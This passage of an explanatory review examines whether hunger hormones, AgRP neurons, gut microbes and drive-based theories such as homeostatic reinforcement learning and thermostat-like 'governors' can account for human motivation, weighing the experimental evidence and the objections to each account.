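# Do simple bodily signals, such as hunger and messages from gut microbes, drive human motivation and choice?

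## What does it mean to say that a bodily signal drives a choice?

Motivation is what starts, directs and sustains a person's behaviour. Some of it clearly begins in the body. People who have gone without water look for it, and people who last ate at breakfast think about lunch. Physiologists have traced many of the chemical and nervous signals behind these wants, and microbiologists have more recently proposed that gut bacteria are another source. Some people conclude from this work that human motives can be reduced to a few simple bodily signals. Whether the evidence supports them depends a good deal on what "drives" means, and an ordinary choice shows how many meanings the word can have.

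Suppose a person leaves a meeting at one o'clock to buy a sandwich. A physiologist might explain this by pointing to an energy deficit, a shortage of fuel in the body. An endocrinologist might name ghrelin, a hormone the stomach releases during fasting. A neuroscientist might name the AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the brain that become active during an energy deficit and make animals eat when stimulated. The person would probably just say "I was hungry", and if pressed might add that the café was open and that they had a long drive ahead with nowhere to stop.

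These answers could all be true. Energy deficit, ghrelin, AgRP activity and the feeling of hunger could be links in one causal chain. The belief about the café and the plan for the drive seem to lie outside that chain, and much of the debate about simple signals is about whether they do.

### Influence, control and reduction

The claim that ghrelin drove the person out of the meeting may mean that ghrelin influenced the choice, or made some difference to it. To test this, an experimenter changes the ghrelin level, keeps everything else the same and looks for a change in what the person does. If lowering ghrelin makes the person leave at ten past one, or buy soup, then ghrelin had an influence, even though the change is small.

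To say that a signal controls a choice is a stronger claim. It means that the signal determines the choice across a wide range of circumstances, roughly as a thermostat's setting determines when the heating comes on. The effect should therefore be large: turning the signal up should make a person go out for a sandwich even if they have just had lunch, and turning it down should keep them in the meeting however good the sandwiches are. The effect should also be specific to eating. If the signal also made people restless, thirsty and talkative, it would be acting on something broader than the motive to eat.

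The reduction claim goes further: human motives are nothing more than a few simple bodily signals and their effects, so knowing the signals would fully explain the motives. On this view, two people with the same fuel reserves, hormone levels and AgRP activity should want the same thing. If one of them stays in the meeting because of a promise to a colleague or a religious fast, a defender of the claim has to explain the promise or the fast in terms of further signals.

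The defender has some room here. The belief that the café is open arguably steers the want for food without creating it, and a claim about motives can leave beliefs alone. The plan for the drive is harder to absorb. The person may eat at one o'clock without any hunger, to avoid being hungry at four. One can reply that the plan still serves a bodily signal, only a future one, but then what moves the person at one o'clock is a forecast, and people can act on a forecast of hunger while feeling full. (Whether a choice with a bodily cause can also be a choice made for a reason is a separate question, and philosophers have their own theories of it.)

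Evidence that a bodily signal influences a choice does not show that it controls the choice, and evidence that it can control behavior in a laboratory does not show that the behavior can be reduced to that signal. A fire alarm will reliably empty an office building, yet on most days people leave because they have finished work. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reported that activating only 800 AgRP neurons made untrained mice eat voraciously within minutes, but did not make them drink. Because the effect is large and specific, this is about as strong as one could ask for as evidence that these cells can control feeding in a mouse. It leaves open how many ordinary mouse meals begin that way, and even more so how many human meals do.

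### The signals and where they come from

Most of these signals are part of homeostasis, the process that keeps a bodily quantity such as energy or water within the range that life needs. *Hypothalamic obesity* traces the idea to the physiologists Claude Bernard (1849) and Walter Cannon (1926), and gives the central role to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that all vertebrates have. On this account, the hypothalamus compares incoming signals with target values, called set points, and triggers hormonal, involuntary and behavioural responses that bring the body back to them. A drive is an internal state, usually set off by a bodily need, that pushes behaviour towards meeting that need. Twentieth-century psychologists built theories of motivation on this concept.

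The thermostat picture fits some quantities better than others. Rogers and Brunstrom (2016), in *Appetite and energy balancing*, accept that the body closely regulates the supply of fuel to its tissues, but argue that this regulation is only loosely linked to appetite. In their view, body fat has a "settling point", a level that depends on the food around a person as well as on feedback from the fat itself.

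Signals about the body's state reach the brain through the blood and through nerves, especially the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brainstem. *Peptide Hormones in Appetite Regulation* (Abdollahi, Adam and Al Musaimi, 2026) describes the vagus as the fast route, carrying signals about a meal to the brain within minutes, while the person is still eating. Five hormones recur in research on appetite.

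| Hormone | Main source | When its level rises | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghrelin | Stomach | During fasting and before meals | Promotes eating |
| CCK (cholecystokinin) | Upper small intestine | During a meal | Ends the meal sooner, largely through the vagus nerve |
| GLP-1 (glucagon-like peptide-1) | Small intestine, mainly its lower part | After food arrives | Slows the emptying of the stomach and restrains appetite |
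| PYY (peptide YY) | End of the small intestine, and colon | After a meal | Restrains appetite |
| Leptin | Fat tissue | As fat stores grow | Restrains appetite over the long term |

The last column simplifies what these hormones do. Abdollahi and colleagues stress that they adjust the activity of brain cells and do not work as separate on and off switches. Many people with obesity have high leptin but still eat heavily because their brains respond weakly to it. Borer (2023), in *Are gastrointestinal signals the principal guides to human appetite and energy balance?*, doubts that the gut hormones directly cause hunger or fullness. Borer points out that ghrelin's reputation for causing hunger rests heavily on an experiment in which infusions raised it above any level the body normally produces. Borer grants that drugs that imitate GLP-1 suppress hunger, but it is still unclear whether the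 natural hormone does so by acting on the brain or merely by slowing the gut.

Dopamine, a chemical messenger between brain cells, is involved in learning. Researchers commonly hold that dopamine neurons in the midbrain provide a reward signal, which is brain activity that makes the behaviour before it more likely to be repeated. If last week's sandwich was good, a reward signal helps to explain why the person turns left towards the same café. These neurons also respond to the state of the body. *Parallels and Overlap* describes how the dopamine system came to be recognised as sensitive to disturbances of homeostasis, along with the circuits that physiologists had traditionally labelled homeostatic.

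The gut microbiome is the community of bacteria and other microbes living in the intestine. Bi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The gut microbiome organ*, think it useful to treat this community as an organ. Among other things, the microbes transform bile acids and ferment carbohydrates that people cannot digest. Fermenting fibre yields short-chain fatty acids, small molecules that can stimulate cells in the gut wall to release the hormones GLP-1 and PYY. Microbes could therefore plausibly affect appetite through this chemical path, but how much they do so is a separate question.

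### Energy deficit, hunger neurons and felt hunger

In everyday speech, "hunger" lumps together a shortage of fuel, the activity of certain brain cells and a conscious sensation. One word is usually enough because these often rise and fall together, but they can also change separately.

Skipping one meal creates only a small shortage of fuel. Rogers and Brunstrom calculate that a lean adult who has just finished lunch stores about 180 times the energy of that lunch, so skipping it would reduce the sandwich buyer's reserve by little more than half of one percent. They compare the body's energy stores to water in a bathtub and the gut to a saucepan that empties into it. A meal fills the saucepan but hardly raises the level of the bath. If appetite depends mostly on how full the gut is, exercise, which draws on the body's stores, should have little effect on the next meal. A meta-analysis they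 cite found that people did not eat meaningfully more after exercise sessions that burned a median of 2,060 kilojoules, about two thirds of the energy in a lunch.

An experiment that Borer describes separates the body's energy supply from the feeling of hunger more directly. Volunteers ate meals of 100 or 500 kilocalories. In some conditions the researchers supplied the missing calories through a vein, and in others the volunteers exercised off nearly all the calories they had eaten. Hunger and fullness depended on the size of the meal they ate. Calories supplied through the vein did not reduce hunger, and calories lost to exercise did not increase it.

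Beaulieu and Blundell (2020), in *The Psychobiology of Hunger*, give bodily need a larger role than Rogers and Brunstrom do. In their studies, people with a higher resting metabolic rate (the rate at which the body uses energy at rest) reported more hunger. People with more lean tissue ate more over a day, though lean tissue accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in intake between people, and body fat accounted for almost none. This need not contradict Rogers and Brunstrom. People whose bodies burn more energy may want more food every day, even though the energy they have burned since breakfast has little effect on when they eat lunch.

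AgRP neurons respond to the sight and smell of food as well as to the body's energy state. During fasting, ghrelin rises and leptin falls, and *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* describes how both changes make AgRP neurons more active. Yet when a hungry animal sees or smells food, the same neurons become less active within seconds, often before the first bite, as *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* describes. The animal's energy deficit has not changed at that point. If human AgRP neurons behave like those of mice, the sandwich buyer's neurons become less active at the counter, before the buyer has eaten anything.

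Felt hunger is the conscious sensation of wanting food. To measure it, researchers typically ask people to mark a point on a 100-millimetre line from no hunger to the greatest hunger they have ever felt. Mice can't do this, so the link between AgRP activity and the feeling of hunger is an inference. In Rogers and Brunstrom's review, well-fed people explaining their ratings mention their last meal, how full their stomach feels and how soon the next mealtime is. Endurance athletes who had run out of stored carbohydrate told Rogers and Brunstrom that the sudden exhaustion did not come with normal hunger. These accounts come from informal conversations, but they are consistent with the drip experiment.

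The feeling may have effects of its own. In *Glucose levels are associated with mood* (Kaduk, Kaeber and colleagues, 2025), 90 healthy adults wore glucose sensors for four weeks and rated their mood, hunger and fullness up to twice a day. Lower glucose went with lower mood, but glucose had no clear connection with mood once the analysis took the hunger and fullness ratings into account. Kaduk and colleagues conclude that people's moods shift when they consciously sense the body's state. The conclusion is reasonable but not secure, because people rated hunger and mood in the same sitting and a bad mood could affect both answers.

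Felt hunger is a weaker predictor of eating than one might expect. Beaulieu and Blundell write that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for eating, "but it is a strong risk factor". *Ingestive Behavior and Precision Nutrition* reports that appetite ratings accounted for only about 25% of the variation in how much people ate, even under the clearest experimental conditions. *Ultraprocessed Foods and Obesity Risk* cites a systematic review of 462 articles, 51.3% of which found no association between appetite ratings and food intake. Poor measurement surely explains some of this, because people often rate their appetite by marking a point on a line, which is a crude record of a sensation. But people also eat because it is noon or because a colleague is going to the café, and they go without when they have no food or no time.

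### Finding out what causes what

Microbes show most clearly why correlations are not enough. Coffee drinkers carry more of the gut bacterium *Lawsonibacter asaccharolyticus* (Manghi, Bhosle and colleagues, 2024, *Coffee consumption is associated with intestinal Lawsonibacter asaccharolyticus abundance and prevalence*), and *Impact of Coffee Consumption on Fructose-Related Metabolic Alterations* reports a 4.5- to 8-fold difference. We would see this correlation if the bacterium thrived on coffee and made its host crave more, but also if people drank coffee because they liked it and the coffee fed the bacterium.

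Something similar happened in research on autism, where several studies had linked the condition to an unusual microbiome. *The interaction of gut microbiota, genetic variation, and diet* summarises a study by Yap and colleagues that compared 99 autistic children with 51 siblings and 97 unrelated children. The children's gut microbes were more strongly associated with age and diet than with diagnosis, and the autistic children ate a narrower range of foods. Yap and colleagues suggest that behaviour comes first, with restricted interests and sensory preferences shaping the diet, which then shapes the microbes.

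To establish the direction of causation, researchers have to change one thing and watch the other. For brain cells, the most precise tool is optogenetics. Researchers use genetically modified animals, an engineered virus or both to make one type of neuron produce a light-sensitive protein, then shine light on those cells through an implanted fibre. Depending on the protein, blue light switches the neurons on or yellow light silences them. Davenport, Güler and Zhang (2024), in *Methodology for Studying Hypothalamic Regulation of Feeding Behaviors*, value the method's precision in time and place but note that the surgery carries risks and that light can damage tissue. For effects that last hours, researchers can instead make the neurons produce a receptor for a designer drug. The most common such drug partly turns into clozapine, which itself affects the brain, so careful researchers also give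 the drug to animals without the receptor.

Destroying AgRP neurons tests whether an animal needs them. Adult mice that lose these neurons eat less and rapidly lose weight, but mice that lose them as newborns eat almost normally, presumably because the developing brain compensates. So a signal that some animals need can be replaceable in others of the same species.

The corresponding tool for microbes is the germ-free animal, usually a mouse, which lives from birth in a sterile isolator. Experimenters can add a single bacterium, or the whole community from a donor's faeces, and see whether the animal's behaviour changes. For example, they could give the coffee bacterium to half of a group of germ-free mice and offer all of them coffee. But germ-free mice have abnormal anatomy and immune systems, so an effect in them may not carry over to ordinary mice. *Approaches to discern if microbiome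 associations reflect causation* also reports much debate over whether the usual transfer methods allow sound conclusions. The recipients' diet can also have a larger effect than the transferred microbes. In *Basal Diet Fed to Recipient Mice Was the Driving Factor for Colitis*, a study of bowel disease, diet mattered more than whether the microbes came from badly or mildly diseased donors.

In studies of people, researchers rely mostly on randomised trials. They assign people at random to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Ideally nobody knows who got which, because people who expect to feel less hungry may report less hunger. Rogers and Brunstrom note that no fully adequate placebo exists for a missed breakfast, so in one of their experiments they used a cover story, telling volunteers that the study was about the time of day.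 Capsules of bacteria and injections are much easier to disguise, although people on a drug that often causes nausea can sometimes guess what they received.

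## What is the case for reducing human motives to a few simple signals?

People who defend the reduction claim seldom set out their argument step by step. In an orderly form it might run like this:

1. An animal survives only if its water, salt, energy and temperature stay within narrow limits, and its brain receives a signal when one of them strays.
2. To want something is to have such a signal. Thirst is the signal of a shortage of water, and a thirsty animal wants a drink because drinking makes the signal fall.
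3. What the animal does next depends on how strong its various signals are and on what it has learned about making them fall.
4. Wants that seem remote from the body, such as a want for money or a law degree, either come from more signals of the same kind or get their pull from the bodily signals through learning.
5. Human motives are therefore nothing over and above a few simple signals and their effects.

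Few people would dispute the premise about survival, and thirst is a good example of a want that looks like a bodily signal. The desire for money or a law degree is harder to explain this way. A defender can always add another signal to explain a want that the others don't, but the conclusion only follows if the list stays short and includes only bodily signals. The theory has faced this problem since the 1940s.

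### Hull and drive reduction

The American psychologist Clark Hull gave the argument its classic form in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). In Hull's theory, a bodily need produces a drive, the drive makes the animal active, and whatever the animal does just before the drive falls becomes more likely next time. A hungry rat that presses a lever and receives food is more likely to press it again because the food reduced its hunger.

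Part of the appeal of drive reduction was that Hull could define reward by its effect on the body. This avoided the circular reasoning of defining a reward as whatever animals seek, then explaining that animals seek things because they are rewarding. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) try to repair the theory, which they say became the dominant theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

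The theory that rewards work by reducing bodily drives had trouble explaining why animals worked for things their bodies did not need. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn a task to get saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories and so cannot reduce an energy deficit. That same year Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would repeatedly open mechanical puzzles made of pins, hooks and hasps for no reward. Food that enters through a vein also poses a problem for the theory, because it meets the body's need but does not act as a reward. A light that comes on before each meal becomes attractive to an animal, as money does to a person, though neither reduces a drive. Animals also eat and drink before they are short of anything.

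Harlow proposed a "manipulation drive" in response, keeping Hull's word "drive" but abandoning most of his theory. No known bodily quantity goes out of range when a monkey has no puzzle to open, and the only evidence for the drive was the behaviour it was meant to explain. According to Juechems and Summerfield in *Where does value come from?*, pure drive-reduction theories fell from favour when researchers came to think that animals would work for pleasant things even when their drives were satisfied.

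### A mind full of thermostats

A group of science bloggers who write as Slime Mold Time Mold revive the idea with a much longer list of drives in their fourteen-part series *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025). They propose to rebuild psychology on the model of the thermostat.

A thermostat has a sensor, a set point and a comparator, which calculates the difference between the sensor's reading and the set point. If the set point is 72°F and the sensor reads 68°F, the comparator produces an error signal of −4, and the furnace runs until the error is zero. Slime Mold Time Mold call any such control system a governor, and argue that the brain has one for every quantity that an animal must regulate through its behaviour. For thirst, the sensor measures how concentrated the blood is, and the set point in humans is around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. They argue that thirst is the error signal,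 because drinking reduces thirst to zero but lowers the blood's concentration only to the set point.

People need salt as well as calories, so there must be several hungers, perhaps dozens, each with its own governor. Slime Mold Time Mold define an emotion as the error signal of a governor that works through behaviour. Fear is the error signal when danger exceeds an acceptable level, and shame is probably the one when a person's status falls too low.

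A person has only one body, so the governors must compete for it, and the series describes this competition as a vote. Each governor votes for actions that it predicts will reduce its error and against actions that it predicts will increase it, with more votes when the error is large. A hamburger gets many votes because the hungers for salt, fat and calories all favour it. Because predicted errors count, the pain governor can stop a hand from touching a hot stove before anything hurts. The action with the most votes wins if its total clears a minimum and beats the runner-up by some margin. If running for the bus gets 152 votes and drinking coffee gets 151, the margin is too small, so the person stands still and misses the bus.

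"Votes" is a metaphor for the strength of competing signals. The idea resembles a respectable neuroscience model, published by Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney in 1999, of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select one action and suppress the others. The scheme also distinguishes differences between people that Hull's theory combined. In an example from Slime Mold Time Mold, Alice has a strong sugar governor with an ordinary set point, so she eats her sweets first but eats no more of them than anyone else. Bob's governor has ordinary strength but a high set point, so he is in no hurry for sweets but eats more of them in the long run. An experimenter could in principle tell the two apart.

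In the series, Slime Mold Time Mold acknowledge that some wants do not fit their model. Curiosity is one, because acting on it often makes people more curious, and nobody dies of leaving it unsatisfied. No governor supports writing a term paper or learning Japanese either, so they provisionally add an "executive function" with a few votes of its own. They suspect that this function may be shame and other social emotions acting together.

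A more basic doubt is whether a theory that includes governors for danger and status still reduces motives to a few simple signals. Unlike blood concentration, someone's standing among their friends is neither simple nor bodily, and estimating it takes memory, language and much guesswork about other minds. The series may be right that status works like a thermostat, but then the theory reduces motives to a common mechanism and leaves open how many signals there are and what they are like. Slime Mold Time Mold say that the first task for experimenters is probably to discover all the different human drives.

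### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin offer a more exact theory with fewer parts. They start from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. This theory does not explain what makes something rewarding, so they add a definition close to Hull's, in which drive is the distance between the body's state and its set points, and reward is the decrease in that distance.

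Suppose the body regulates several quantities, with levels h₁, h₂ and so on, and set points s₁, s₂ and so on. The drive is

D = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where n and m are numbers that determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome changes the state from h to h + k, the reward is

r = D(h) − D(h + k).

The simplest case has one quantity, say energy, with a set point of 100. If n is twice m, the formula becomes D = (100 − h)². The animal then eats a meal that adds 10 units of energy.

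| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 95 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 98 | 4 | 64 | −60 |

The meal is the same in every row, but its value depends on the animal's starting level. At 80, the meal is worth a great deal. At 95, it takes the animal as far above the set point as it was below, so it is worth nothing. At 98, it leaves the animal farther from the set point than before, so it works as a punishment.

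With two quantities, one need can reduce the reward from meeting another, so the model needs no separate mechanism for competition between needs. Setting n = 4 and m = 2 gives the same results as before when only energy is out of range. An animal 20 units short of energy gets a reward of 300 from the meal if it has all the water it needs. If it is also 30 units short of water, the reward is only about 79, because thirst makes up most of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

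The theory's main mathematical result is that an animal seeking this kind of reward will also look after its body, provided that it discounts the future. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. For any route that ends at the set point,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Since D₀ is fixed, the route with the most reward must be the route with the least accumulated drive. Without discounting, γ equals 1, the second term disappears and every route is worth the same. An animal at 80 that eats two meals of 10 units earns 300 + 100 = 400. An animal that first starves down to 60 and then eats 40 units at once earns −1,200 + 1,600, which is also 400. With γ at 0.9, the steady eater earns 390 and the starving one 240. So the habit of preferring rewards now, which often looks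 like a weakness, could have a bodily purpose.

### How cues and plans acquire value

Reinforcement learning explains why animals value a light that predicts food, which Hull had no good explanation for. The learner estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation, and corrects the estimate when the outcome is better or worse than expected. Because the estimate includes the value of the next situation, value spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. If a hungry person gets a reward of 300 from a sandwich, then after enough visits, walking through the café door will have a value near 300. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, turning the corner towards the door will be worth about 270, and leaving the office about 243. Money could get its value in the same way, from everything that people have bought with it.

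This theory can also explain why animals and people act before a need arises. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, which suggests that their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated animal learns to do this because warming up early reduces its total deviation from normal temperature later. Someone who eats at one o'clock to avoid being hungry on the road at four may be doing something similar, though the rats had days of practice and the driver may never have made the trip before.

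Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates a food's effect on the body from its taste and smell, because digestion takes too long. In their account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate that effect. Food that enters a vein has no taste, so the estimate is zero. They support this with a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals could peck keys for water. The animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Yet water by either route satisfied their thirst, and they stopped working after the same total amount.

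This is a good but incomplete answer to the saccharin problem. If animals learn the value of tastes, a rat with long experience of saccharin should gradually lose interest in it, so the answer works best if evolution has fixed part of the value of sweetness. The theory does not explain Harlow's monkeys. Keramati and Gutkin say it applies only to rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards and the reward of novelty for later work.

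The theory also needs a special adjustment for very tasty food. Some animals go on eating it after they have met their energy needs, so Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that does not depend on the drive. With T at 100, the reward for the meal at an energy level of 98 rises from -60 to 40, and the animal eats past its set point. They show that, in the squared version of the theory, the bonus has exactly the same effect on behaviour as a higher set point. In this example, it is equivalent to raising the set point from 100 to 105, or to the animal underestimating its own energy by 5 units.

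That equivalence matters for the reduction claim. When meals are all one size, the animal's overeating could mean that it enjoys the food for its own sake, that its set point is 105, or that it misreads its own body. Only the last two explanations keep to the rule that all reward is a fall in drive. Varying the meal size would help to tell the three apart, because a bonus of 100 looks like a smaller shift in the set point when the meal is larger, and a real set point should not depend on portion size.

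### The salt-starved rats

Most theories of learned value imply that an animal will avoid a cue that has only ever preceded something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a change in the body could immediately reverse this avoidance.

They trained twelve rats in a chamber with retractable metal levers. When one lever appeared, with a particular sound, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution in the same way, and nothing followed a third. The rats could not avoid the salt and clearly hated it. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away when the salt lever came out, and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

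The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe sodium deficiency, a state the animals had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. Within seconds of the salt lever's first appearance, the rats went up to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. When they later tasted the salt, they licked their lips and paws as rats do for sugar. Some days after their sodium levels had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the concentrated salt again.

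Learning from past reward alone cannot explain this. The rats had had only bad experiences with the lever, and when they first approached it they had had no chance to learn that salt would now taste good. A rat that relied only on past experience would have stayed away until it tasted the salt again, then changed its behaviour gradually. Twelve rats is a small group, but nearly all reversed their behaviour, and comparison with the other two levers rules out a general increase in activity or interest in levers.

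Brain measurements fit the behaviour. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons in the midbrain became less active than at rest when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced a larger peak in activity than sugar had.

Robinson and Berridge explain their result with a theory of "incentive salience", the pull that a cue exerts on an animal. They use a version of the theory from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), with a factor κ (kappa) for the body's current state. In their formula, the brain adds the logarithm of κ to the cue's learned value. When the animal is in the same state as in training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the learned disgust remains. Sodium deficiency raises κ, and a large enough κ makes the total positive.

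Only one form of homeostatic reinforcement learning can make the same prediction. The simplest form stores a learned value for each action in each state, so it has no learned values for the depleted state, which these rats had never experienced. Keramati and Gutkin also describe a form in which the animal learns which events follow others. In this form, a rat short of sodium expects salt when it sees the lever, and because salt would reduce its drive, the lever becomes attractive. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to sodium appetite in a similar way, with a drive function that combines the taste of salt with the body's need for it.

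However, Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats newly in need of salt did not carry out actions that would have obtained it until they had tasted salt again in their new state. If rats calculated how much each option would reduce a drive, they should have carried out those actions immediately in those studies too. Robinson and Berridge think the lever made the difference, because it was a distinctive cue in front of the animal that the bodily state could make attractive. If so, bodily need more readily changes how attractive a visible object is than how much an animal values a remembered action.

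The salt experiment is probably the best single piece of evidence for the reductionist view. A change in a few bodily signals turned the rats' disgust into desire without any new experience of salt. But the signals did not do this alone, since the rats also had to know which lever was paired with salt. Salt is also an unusually favourable example. The paper on the dopamine experiment describes it as the only food its researchers know of that can either punish or reward an animal, depending on the state of its body. Hunger makes bread more attractive, but few people with a full stomach find it as repellent as the rats first found that lever.

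### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and writes about motivation in the brain, responds to *The Mind in the Wheel* in *Re SMTM*. He agrees that people have innate drives and that neuroscience should make it a priority to find out how they work, but he objects to making feedback control into a theory of everything the brain does.

One anatomical objection concerns the AgRP neurons, the obvious place to look for a governor of hunger if there is one. Byrnes notes that ghrelin, PYY and leptin all act on these cells, whose outputs affect eating, pain tolerance, heat production and, probably less directly, the feeling of hunger. This is certainly feedback, but it is hard to identify a part that stores a target or one that subtracts the current level from it. When asked whether the circuit has a set point, a comparator and an error signal, Byrnes answers "kinda, but not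 really per se".

Keramati and Gutkin offer a partial reply, arguing that one can describe even a settling point, such as the one Rogers and Brunstrom propose for body fat, mathematically as a set point. If so, their equations can work whether or not the brain contains a set point, and their success is no evidence that it does. *The Mind in the Wheel* depends on the stronger claim that the brain does contain set points, because the series explains paranoia, for instance, by faults in separate parts of the fear governor. Slime Mold Time Mold do leave open whether a hunger governor controls leptin or leptin plays some other role.

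Byrnes's most damaging objection is to the claim that pleasure comes from correcting an error. It is useful to say that a salty meal corrects a shortage of salt. But one could also say that a beautiful view corrects a shortage of beautiful views, a joke corrects a shortage of laughter, and heroin corrects a shortage of heroin. Extended this way, the claim becomes a tautology, because it is true of any pleasure and nothing could count against it. Byrnes prefers to say that pleasure is a brain signal that something good is happening, and that restoring a bodily balance is one important case.

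Slime Mold Time Mold's account of an experiment in which fourteen men ate pizza illustrates the problem. The men ate about 1,500 calories on average when asked to eat until they were comfortably full, and more than 3,000 when asked to eat until they could not manage another bite. Slime Mold Time Mold attributed the extra pizza to one or more "please the researchers" governors, which kept the men eating until the satiety governor was strong enough to stop them. The men may well have wanted to please the researchers, but calling that want a governor adds nothing unless someone can say what it measures and what its set point is.

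The series does contain a possible defence. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that satisfaction exhausts a drive but not a mere preference. People who love salty food stop eating it for a while once they have had enough, whereas people who like the smell of lavender should go on liking it about equally. This gives the theory a test it can fail. Curiosity seems to fail it, since satisfying curiosity often produces more, yet curiosity plainly moves people. The test is also too easy to pass, because people tire of a song after ten hearings and few would infer a song governor. A stricter test would require a measurable quantity that researchers can lower to increase the want and restore to reduce it. Sodium passes that test, but nobody has yet shown how to apply it to status.

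Byrnes also disputes the voting, arguing that the drives contribute to a reward signal, which trains the person's voluntary behaviour over time. Slime Mold Time Mold reject the whole idea of reward. They imagine a mouse in a cage with a red lever that raises the temperature and a blue lever that lowers it. When the cage is hot, the mouse learns that blue is good and red is bad. It presses blue until the cage is cold and blue becomes bad as well. It then presses neither lever, although red would warm it up. Slime Mold Time Mold conclude that the brain does not represent value at all, and that each governor instead keeps its own record of what the levers do to body temperature.

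The example counts against a learner that attaches one fixed value to each lever, but not against Keramati and Gutkin's, which factors in the mouse's temperature when calculating the reward. Byrnes similarly argues that eating a doughnut when hungry and eating one when full are different events, which a brain can value differently. The expectation of relief can also itself motivate a cold mouse to press the red lever.

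Byrnes's arguments against voting vary in strength. People sometimes avoid drinking so that they will not need to urinate later, and Byrnes asks how a bladder governor with no current error could cause this. That seems answerable, since Slime Mold Time Mold already allow for predicted errors. It is harder to see how separate governors, each with its own records, would account for knowledge that serves none of them in particular, such as how to spell. Byrnes also complains that the governors are vague, half-personified components, and they do resemble subagents, which are parts of a mind with their own goals.

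The dispute matters for the reduction claim. If drives directly influence every action, a person's motives at any moment come from the drives active then. If drives mainly train behaviour through reward, a want can outlast the need that produced it. A retired shopkeeper might still enjoy seeing a full till long after needing the money for food. Bodily signals would then be part of the want's history, which measuring the shopkeeper's hormones today would not reveal.

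### Goals as learned set points

Byrnes's account, like every theory that explains behaviour by reinforcement, requires a source of reward. In a video game the program awards points, but Juechems and Summerfield observe that nothing in nature does this. An apple gives an animal a taste, and the animal has to work out what the taste is worth. They call this the reward paradox. They think part of the answer is that evolution built in ways of valuing food, warmth and rest. But a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam, and it would be odd to explain a moral conviction as another bodily signal.

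Their solution extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory. They suggest that people learn new set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth or professional status, and that value comes from reducing the distance to them. Their example is a student choosing a career. Standard reinforcement learning seems to require the student to compare an impossible number of futures. The problem becomes manageable if the student first adopts the goal of becoming a lawyer. Law school then reduces the distance to that goal, good exam results reduce the distance to law school, and studying tonight reduces the distance to good results.

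Some suggestive evidence comes from a study of taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful, as if they had a set point for the day's income. Economists have argued over that finding. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, volunteers stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended on the imbalance in the zoo as well as on what was on offer. Activity in one region at the front of the brain tracked how much each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the choices themselves mainly show that people can follow an incentive. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge a related limit, that lions and elephants were both converted into money.

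They also concede that some behaviour comes from liking alone, such as eating an extra bite of dessert when full, and that wealth often has no obvious set point because rich people go on wanting more. Even so, their theory is probably the most promising way to explain the pursuit of money and law degrees in the same terms as thirst. But it considerably weakens the reductionist's case. Two students with the same bodily signals could have different aims, one working towards law school and the other training to be a nurse. The theory would explain the difference by the goals they had learned, and measuring their present bodily needs would not show which student had which goal.

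## How does hunger make an animal seek food and eat?

Hunger should be much easier to trace to bodily signals than a wish to become a lawyer, so it is a good place to look for a few simple signals that control a motive. In mice, neuroscientists have traced hunger from hormones in the blood to particular brain cells and then to the animal's behavior. Most of this work concerns the AgRP neurons, which sit in the arcuate nucleus, a small cluster of cells at the base of the hypothalamus.

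### From an energy deficit to a meal

Rising ghrelin and falling leptin and insulin make a fasting mouse's AgRP neurons more active, according to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation*. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave the AgRP neurons of live mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. After they injected ghrelin, the glow began to increase in about half a minute and was 71% brighter at five minutes.

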